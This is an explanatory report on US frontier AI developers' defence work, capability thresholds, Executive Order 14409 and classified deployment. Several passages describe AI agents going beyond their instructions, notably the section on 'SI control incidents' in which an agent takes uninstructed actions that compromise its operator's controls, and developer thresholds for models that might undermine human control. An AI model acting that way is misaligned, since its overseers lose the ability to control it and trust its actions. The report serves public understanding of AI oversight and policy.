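# Frontier AI developers in government and defence systems, and how capability thresholds change what counts as success

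## What does it mean for AI developers to be integrated with government and defence?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best-known American examples. All four first offered these models mainly to businesses and the public, and have since taken on work for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Some of that work runs on classified networks.

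"Integration" is a loose word for arrangements that have little in common except that an AI developer supplies the model. It covers both an army clerk using a chatbot to shorten a memo and a company letting government specialists test a model before anyone else outside the company can use it.

### Frontier models and how users reach them

A frontier AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from very large amounts of text, code and images, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. It can summarise a report, translate, write software or answer questions. With access to software tools, it can also act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them.

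The US government defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes this definition. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 would not meet it now. An agency that takes two years to approve a purchase may therefore end up with a model well behind what its staff can use at home.

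A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. The developer's control therefore depends partly on where the weights are kept. In the most familiar arrangement, a person types into a web page or a program sends a request over the internet, and servers under the developer's control run the model and return the answer. The developer can update the model overnight, screen requests and close accounts. In a government cloud, a cloud company runs the model in data centres that meet official security rules, and the customer's data stay within that secure environment. On a closed network, a copy of the model runs on machines with no outside connection, so the developer cannot monitor requests or update the model unless the customer provides a way to do so.

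The Pentagon has both connected and closed networks. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes NIPRNet as unclassified and connected to the internet. It describes SIPRNet, which is for classified information, and JWICS, which is for top-secret material, as air-gapped, or isolated from outside networks.

Most military users never deal with the developer. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) reported that the regional and functional commands, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office reached commercial models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software. Others used the models inside data platforms they already had, such as Advana and the Maven Smart System.

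### What changed after Project Maven

The name Maven originally referred to an older kind of military AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts could not keep up with incoming material that included millions of hours of video. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* records how Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, explained the plan at a conference that year. The software would pick out objects in still and moving images, starting with 38 classes chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. Government analysts and a contractor first had to clean and label the imagery it would learn from. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and he said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

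A system like this has one task, and its buyer can define a good result in advance. Testers can count how often the software detects real trucks and how often it marks trucks that aren't there, and they can time analysts with and without it.

A general-purpose model arrives with many abilities, most of which no military customer requested. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, concluded that systems relying in part on a shared, multi-purpose capability might therefore serve some functions better than the "individual bespoke tools" used before. In 2017, Cukor had told his audience that no "black box" existed that would deliver the AI the government needed. By 2025, the Pentagon could start with a finished commercial model and look for tasks to give it.

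This makes the model easier to spread but harder to judge. A commander who has seen it summarise reports well still knows little about how it will plan a convoy or search software for flaws. New abilities also tend to appear first in a commercial product, on the developer's timetable, so a release aimed at office workers and programmers can change what an army or its opponent can do. A developer that wants to stay out of some part of warfare can no longer just decline to build the product for it, because the product already exists. The developer has to set terms for its use and find a way to enforce them.

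### Four degrees of integration

Selling office tools is the lightest form of integration. The Pentagon's workforce can use commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini was already available there when officials announced on 31 August 2026 that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). These uses are mostly mundane. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) gave technical support and finding files as typical of how the armed services had been using generative AI.

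Deploying a model on classified networks is more demanding for both the developer and the government, because the model works on secret material and people may plan operations around its availability. Anthropic's model Claude is the clearest example, partly because of the effort the Pentagon made to remove it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration in September 2026, which followed a dispute over whether Anthropic could set limits on military use. OpenAI agreed earlier in the year to deploy its models in classified settings, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with AI suppliers also concern classified networks.

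A developer or its customer may also adapt a model to military work by training it further on military material, giving it different standing instructions, or changing what it refuses to do. Commercial models refuse many requests about weapons and attacks, which is a sensible precaution with anonymous members of the public but can obstruct a targeting officer's work. In the same September article, Vincent cited US officials who reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", based on documents that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A request is weaker evidence than a delivered product, and it does not show how often any military model in service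 refuses a task.

Sharing unreleased models for testing is a different relationship, in which the government acts as an examiner and need not buy anything. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with two American developers. Their central term gave the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the law firm Covington (2024). NSM-25 then made the institute the main point of contact for voluntary testing in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

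President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up another voluntary process for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

A company can do any one of these things without the others. The 2024 testing agreements, for instance, came almost a year before the Pentagon's large awards to frontier developers.

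### From Google's withdrawal to the awards of July 2025

Google, one of Maven's first commercial partners, was also the first to leave. It signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 to help analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* reported her remarks.

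The work continued without Google. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Google executive Kent Walker confirmed that the company would not renew its contract and said another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. Google's refusal caused the Pentagon some delay and embarrassment, but the department could find a replacement.

In 2018 Google also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The principles distinguished between general-purpose tools, tools that Google integrates for a customer, and custom solutions, and treated this distinction as one factor in judging harmful uses. The distinction remains more useful than the list, because Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025 (AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

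OpenAI had changed its usage policies a year earlier. Until 10 January 2024 they banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version kept a rule against using the service to harm people, with weapons as an example, but dropped the reference to the military. The Intercept reported the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told the publication that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security uses, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

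Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new text replaced safety with legality, since much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the wording left room to support military operations as long as nobody called the product a weapon. Both were judging the policy's wording and could not see how OpenAI would apply it. The old ban had been uncertain too, because OpenAI had earlier declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it. Still, the change mattered because it replaced a rule about the customer with a rule about use, which a company can apply only if it knows, or trusts, what the customer is doing. By October of that year, Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "veering into the world of defense and military contracts".

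On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", which are procedures in which agents carry out parts of a job. Each award had a ceiling of 200 million dollars. A ceiling is the most that the government may spend, and the sum it pays can be far smaller. Press accounts often leave out this distinction. NDTV Profit, for example, later wrote of Anthropic's "$200 million contract".

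Albon noted that the Pentagon's announcement did not specify the missions, though the Pentagon had earlier named intelligence analysis, logistics, campaigning and data collection as areas of interest. She added that Grok was under scrutiny at the time because an update had led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments. An army that uses a model built for the general market has to consider how the next update might change the model's behaviour. More detail on all four companies' dealings with the military came out only in September 2026, when Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published records that The Intercept had sued to get.

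### Who judges success

Three parties decide whether any of this has worked, and they use different measures.

A developer looks at how widely customers use its models, what they pay and whether they keep to its terms. OpenAI published national-security principles on 8 July 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the main ones. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions.

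A government customer, such as a military command or an intelligence agency, wants a model that does the job it is asked to do. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" reflects this point of view. When a model declines a task, the customer may count it as a failure even though the developer counts it as a safeguard working.

The state as a whole has to consider adversaries, civilian computer networks and the law as well as any single mission. Its stated measures of success have changed with the administration. In NSM-25, the Biden White House wrote that success would depend on both technological pre-eminence and American leadership in setting international norms. In June 2026, President Trump replaced that document with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he ordered agencies to make frontier models broadly available to national-security staff "without delay". He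 also required that the systems be reliable and controllable, and that no company be able to disable or materially modify them without the government's knowledge and approval.

Rising capability may change all these measures. While a model mostly drafts memos, fast adoption and wide release are reasonable signs of success, because its mistakes usually do little harm and a rival gains little from a copy. Once it can break into computer systems, serious harm can follow if its weights are stolen, an agent goes beyond its instructions or a supplier withdraws at a bad moment. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, finds that Executive Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reads the order and NSPM-11 together as a turn towards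 a more "custodial" stance, although both directives still call for faster adoption.

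## What is a capability threshold, and who decides that a model has crossed one?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a government applies different rules to a model because it has become useful or dangerous enough to need them. A company whose model crosses one may have to guard the model's weights more closely, limit who can use it, or show it to officials before release.

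Earlier American policy used a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but nobody can tell from it what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the federal threshold he set up in 2026 refers to ability instead.

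Ability is harder to measure. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, the tester knows it can do so, but a failure may only reflect the tools, instructions and time it was given. Developers therefore often act when they can no longer rule an ability out, rather than waiting for proof that the model has it.

### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two levels, High and Critical, since April 2025. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It applies the levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself.

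OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's staff look for these abilities with automated tests, then with slower examination led by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A High model needs safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs them during development because someone could steal it, or one of its agents could do damage, before it is released.

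OpenAI went from treating a model as High in cybersecurity to naming one Critical in just under seven months. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High as a precaution, without claiming to have proved that it met the definition. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with limits on access to its full cyber abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, counted that release among the events behind new calls for public reporting of AI incidents. OpenAI's highest level changed the safeguards required before release but did not prevent release, and OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were good enough.

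In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and promised to stop training or deploying a model if it could not provide the safeguards for that model's level. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not shown that the model could do so. The higher level meant filters aimed at weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

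Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic still ties safeguards to abilities such as helping with biological weapons or automating AI research, but it would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety when a rival is close, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation.

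Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each level to give testers some warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cyber level in 2025, but Google concluded that it had not reached the level itself. When a model does reach a level, Google must consider tighter security for its weights and, before a wide release, review a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

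No outside body reconciles these definitions. The same model might be Critical under OpenAI's rules but below a formal level under another company's. Each company can also rewrite its own rules.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after months of alarm about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes two stricter drafts, an early one that would have made government review mandatory and a later one that set the review period at 90 days. According to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to impede the American lead over China.

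David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because developers could fit it around their other preparations without delaying a launch. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes his view that the review should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to each new version number, though the order contains no such test.

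Section 3 of the White House's official text gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury leads this work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

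The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Read literally, the sentence is about where the threshold lies. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to mean that the NSA also decides which models meet the threshold, which has become the usual reading.

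The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. The framework gives the government up to 30 days of access, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order counts those 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as press accounts often say, so the public may wait longer.

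The government also helps the developer choose those partners. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Some official involvement is sensible, since CISA may know which water utility or hospital network is most exposed. But it also gives officials influence over who receives a commercially valuable privilege. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this influence against companies it was in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk and which had sued.

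The ability that makes a model subject to review also makes it useful to defenders, which is why the government wants some organisations to have such models. Under Section 2 of the order, CISA is to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. In Section 4, Trump tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

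### How voluntary is the review?

The clause against licensing at the end of Section 3 also means that the section cannot be read to authorize mandatory preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing.

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system, because the agency is to develop its benchmark and define covered models whether or not they cooperate. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that disputes a "covered model" label cannot rely on the order alone to challenge it in court.

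The ban on licensing also does not affect powers under other laws. In June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also describes the government working closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. After the export controls on Anthropic's models, other developers had good reason to accept an invitation to cooperate.

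Adam Conner goes further, calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No developer needs a permit under the order, so the phrase overstates what the order requires, but it describes the pressure on a large American company more accurately. That pressure does not reach everyone. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the system depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

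The Congressional Research Service identifies gaps that could appear even among American firms. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### What officials have put in place since June

CISA issued a binding directive to civilian agencies on 10 June and linked it to how quickly AI can find and exploit software flaws. Biometric Update describes this as the clearest enforceable measure to follow from the order's call for new directives. The directive binds the agencies defending their networks and places no duty on AI developers.

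The framework for developers was ready by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House chose not to publish it. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, sources later told Axios.

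Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on such meetings. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

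Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine something close to what customers will get. But by then the developer has trained the model, and its staff may have been using it for weeks, so the review can do little about theft or an agent's misconduct during development. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, is meant to apply during development.

The loose definition also leaves some developers unsure which models it covers. A source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That may work for the few large firms in regular contact with officials, but smaller companies have less to go on. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models or thresholds counted, or who the trusted partners were.

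Participation is also hard to measure. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October. The public record does not show how many models the government has examined under it, or whether a review has led a developer to change one.

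Later guidance dealt with agents that do things nobody told them to do, a danger that a benchmark of cyber ability does not measure. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident", in which SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The agencies do not count an outsider tricking the agent as the primary cause of a control incident. The practices include giving agents only the access they need and having a quick way to shut them down.

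### The American and British testing bodies

Before the NSA acquired its role, the main federal tester of frontier models was the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a small civilian office within NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that had agreed to let the government test their models. CAISI cannot block a release, but Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* suggested that its reviews could affect how and when a model reaches the public.

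That same month, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order largely favoured the NSA but left Commerce a consultative role through NIST.

CAISI had also told the public about the capabilities of models it examined. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was then told to stop publishing its findings, and Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* summarised the news. *CAISI Letter* (2026), on the website of Republican Senator Budd, raised these reports alongside the new classified benchmark. Together, the directive and the benchmark moved government testing away from a body that published some of its results and towards an agency that normally publishes very little.

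The office has changed names again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November it had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics affect its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and influence. The Associated Press did not report any case of the White House altering a result.

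The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and took its present name in 2025. It tests models by agreement with developers, often before release, but has no power to license or ban them. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. The institute can also give other parts of the British state access to models. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute, according to an April report by Axios, *Scoop* (2026).

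A civilian institute can publish more than an intelligence agency can, but it depends on developers for access. The NSA knows far more about how states attack networks, but it also breaks into foreign systems, so it may want to use the ability it is assessing.

### Can anyone outside check the result?

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok objects to a classified test on democratic grounds. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. Researchers and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even a model's developers may not learn the result if they lack security clearance. An error, or a decision to treat a favoured company leniently, could therefore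 go unnoticed.

According to Hickok, the main reason for secrecy is that an adversary who could study the benchmark might work out which attacks the government can detect and which it would miss. A developer who had the questions could also train a model to do well, or badly, on them.

These are good reasons for hiding the test questions and detailed results, but much weaker reasons for hiding the rules of the process. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, notes that the framework is not classified. A critic quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, argued that the agencies implementing it cannot claim executive privilege and that their final decisions are "textbook public records". Officials could publish who may submit a model, what happens during the 30 days and how many models they have examined without revealing any tests to an enemy. Auditors with security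 clearance could check the material that stays secret.

A statement on cryptography shows how little the public may be told. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They concluded that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the systems concerned, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Naming them might have shown attackers where to look, but withholding the names left banks and other users with no way to check the reassurance.

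A common objection to developers assessing their own models is that they profit from releasing them. They also define the threshold, choose the tests and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to rely on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence.

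Companies can partly justify judging their own models because they have the most access and can test throughout training, whereas an outside examiner may get a few weeks at the end. They also sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI put Astra in its most dangerous category despite having little commercial reason to do so, and this brought extra controls and unwelcome attention. But an honest judgment about one model doesn't guarantee a correct judgment about the next, and outsiders see only the findings a company chooses to publish.

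Independent evaluators could help if they had secure access and the freedom to publish. The Associated Press notes that the large developers can currently limit what evaluators see and can stop using them. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose and pay these auditors, so the value of the audits depends largely on whether auditors can report unwelcome findings to someone other than the client.

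## How does a commercial model reach a classified network?

Even after a model passes a government test, its developer needs a contract, an approved cloud to run the model in, permission to connect to the military network, access to military data, and software that lets analysts and soldiers use the model. Several companies usually divide this work. A developer may supply only the model, while a cloud company runs it and a software firm such as Palantir builds the interface.

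### The contract

The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through "other transaction" agreements. Congress lets the Pentagon sign these for research and prototypes without following most procurement rules, which govern how agencies run competitions, audit costs and claim rights in a supplier's technology. These agreements are usually quicker to reach and less daunting for a company that has never worked for the military. They also have fewer standard clauses, so the two sides negotiate more of the terms themselves.

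*Pentagon Awards AI Contracts to OpenAI, xAI, Google, and Anthropic* describes a single framework run through Tradewind, a Pentagon purchasing scheme. Each company could receive task orders (individual jobs) up to its ceiling. The OpenAI award that the press reported in June 2025 was part of this framework, not an additional 200 million dollars.

The contract records behind Biddle's September account run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They show that all four companies had promised more than software. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on coming models and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for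 adopting AI.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's change of policy in 2024, told Biddle that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

The deals began as prototypes, and the Pentagon later negotiated amendments to extend them to classified networks. Under OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, company engineers are to work alongside government staff to help them install and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations.

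The request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in another OpenAI document, a version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. OpenAI told Biddle that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

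OpenAI concedes in its explanation that the Pentagon proposed the wording. Whether OpenAI accepted it is still disputed, and an unredacted copy of the signed contract would probably settle the matter.

### Security approval and the 30-day target

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on how sensitive their data is. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret information, and Level 7 covers still more sensitive material. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, examines a cloud service and gives it a provisional authorisation for a particular level. An official responsible for the military system that will use the cloud then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, signs an authorisation to operate (ATO).

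These approvals mainly cover data and network security: who can log in, where information travels and how staff would notice an intruder. A model can run in a very secure cloud and still give wrong answers. An ATO is therefore poor evidence that a model is good at intelligence work, or that an agent will stay within its instructions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shorten the process in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth ordered the CDAO to agree a schedule with suppliers for giving the military the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. He also wanted each part of the department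 to accept the others' ATOs quickly instead of repeating the work, and he set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute.

The same memorandum gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a model does and what people intend it to do.

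Speed and use became official measures of success. The CDAO must report monthly on how fast its leading AI projects deploy, and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Usage figures can be misleading, because an order to use AI raises them whether or not the work improves. One official told Vincent in September that subordinates had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, partly to make them learn.

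The 30-day target also starts from public release. If a developer limits a powerful model to approved users, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with some cyber abilities, there may be no public release to count from.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that seven companies would deploy AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use". Noury, in Military Times, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon later added Oracle, according to Financial Express.

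These eight companies could not all replace Claude in the same way. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, make frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are better known for the cloud services that run other companies' models, and Nvidia for the chips those services use. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source AI, as DW notes, so a customer could run and alter its own copy without asking the company.

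OpenAI and SpaceX had already deployed tools for military scenarios, and the new agreements let the Pentagon extend their use to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

The Pentagon disclosed much less about the terms. It did not immediately answer Noury's question about money, and officials did not explain in detail how the military would use the tools. They mentioned combining data, improving situational awareness and helping people make decisions, which could describe almost any military software.

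The phrase "lawful operational use" could mean that a supplier has accepted every lawful use, or only that the Pentagon intends to obey the law. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon rules out some uses, such as directing autonomous weapons. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether all eight companies accepted the same terms.

### Data, Maven and GenAI.mil

An analyst can't use a model to find out what a drone filmed this morning unless someone has connected the model to current data, and military organisations often guard their data from one another. In the January strategy, Hegseth gave them 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data and how to access it. He also authorised the CDAO to order the release of any department data to a user with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal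 within seven days to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Connecting a model to many catalogues could make it much more useful, but it also makes mistakes more serious. A person with a secret clearance normally sees only the files needed for a particular job. The model could combine scattered facts for someone who should not have all of them, unless the system checks each user's permissions every time.

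The 2025 awards used existing data platforms such as Advana and Maven as a shortcut. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* also lists the Edge Data Mesh. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates, grew out of the 2017 project and is now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, analysts gathered satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used Maven to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

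GenAI.mil is a Pentagon platform for everyday tasks such as writing documents and doing research, intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Hegseth announced it on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the platform was cleared for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret.

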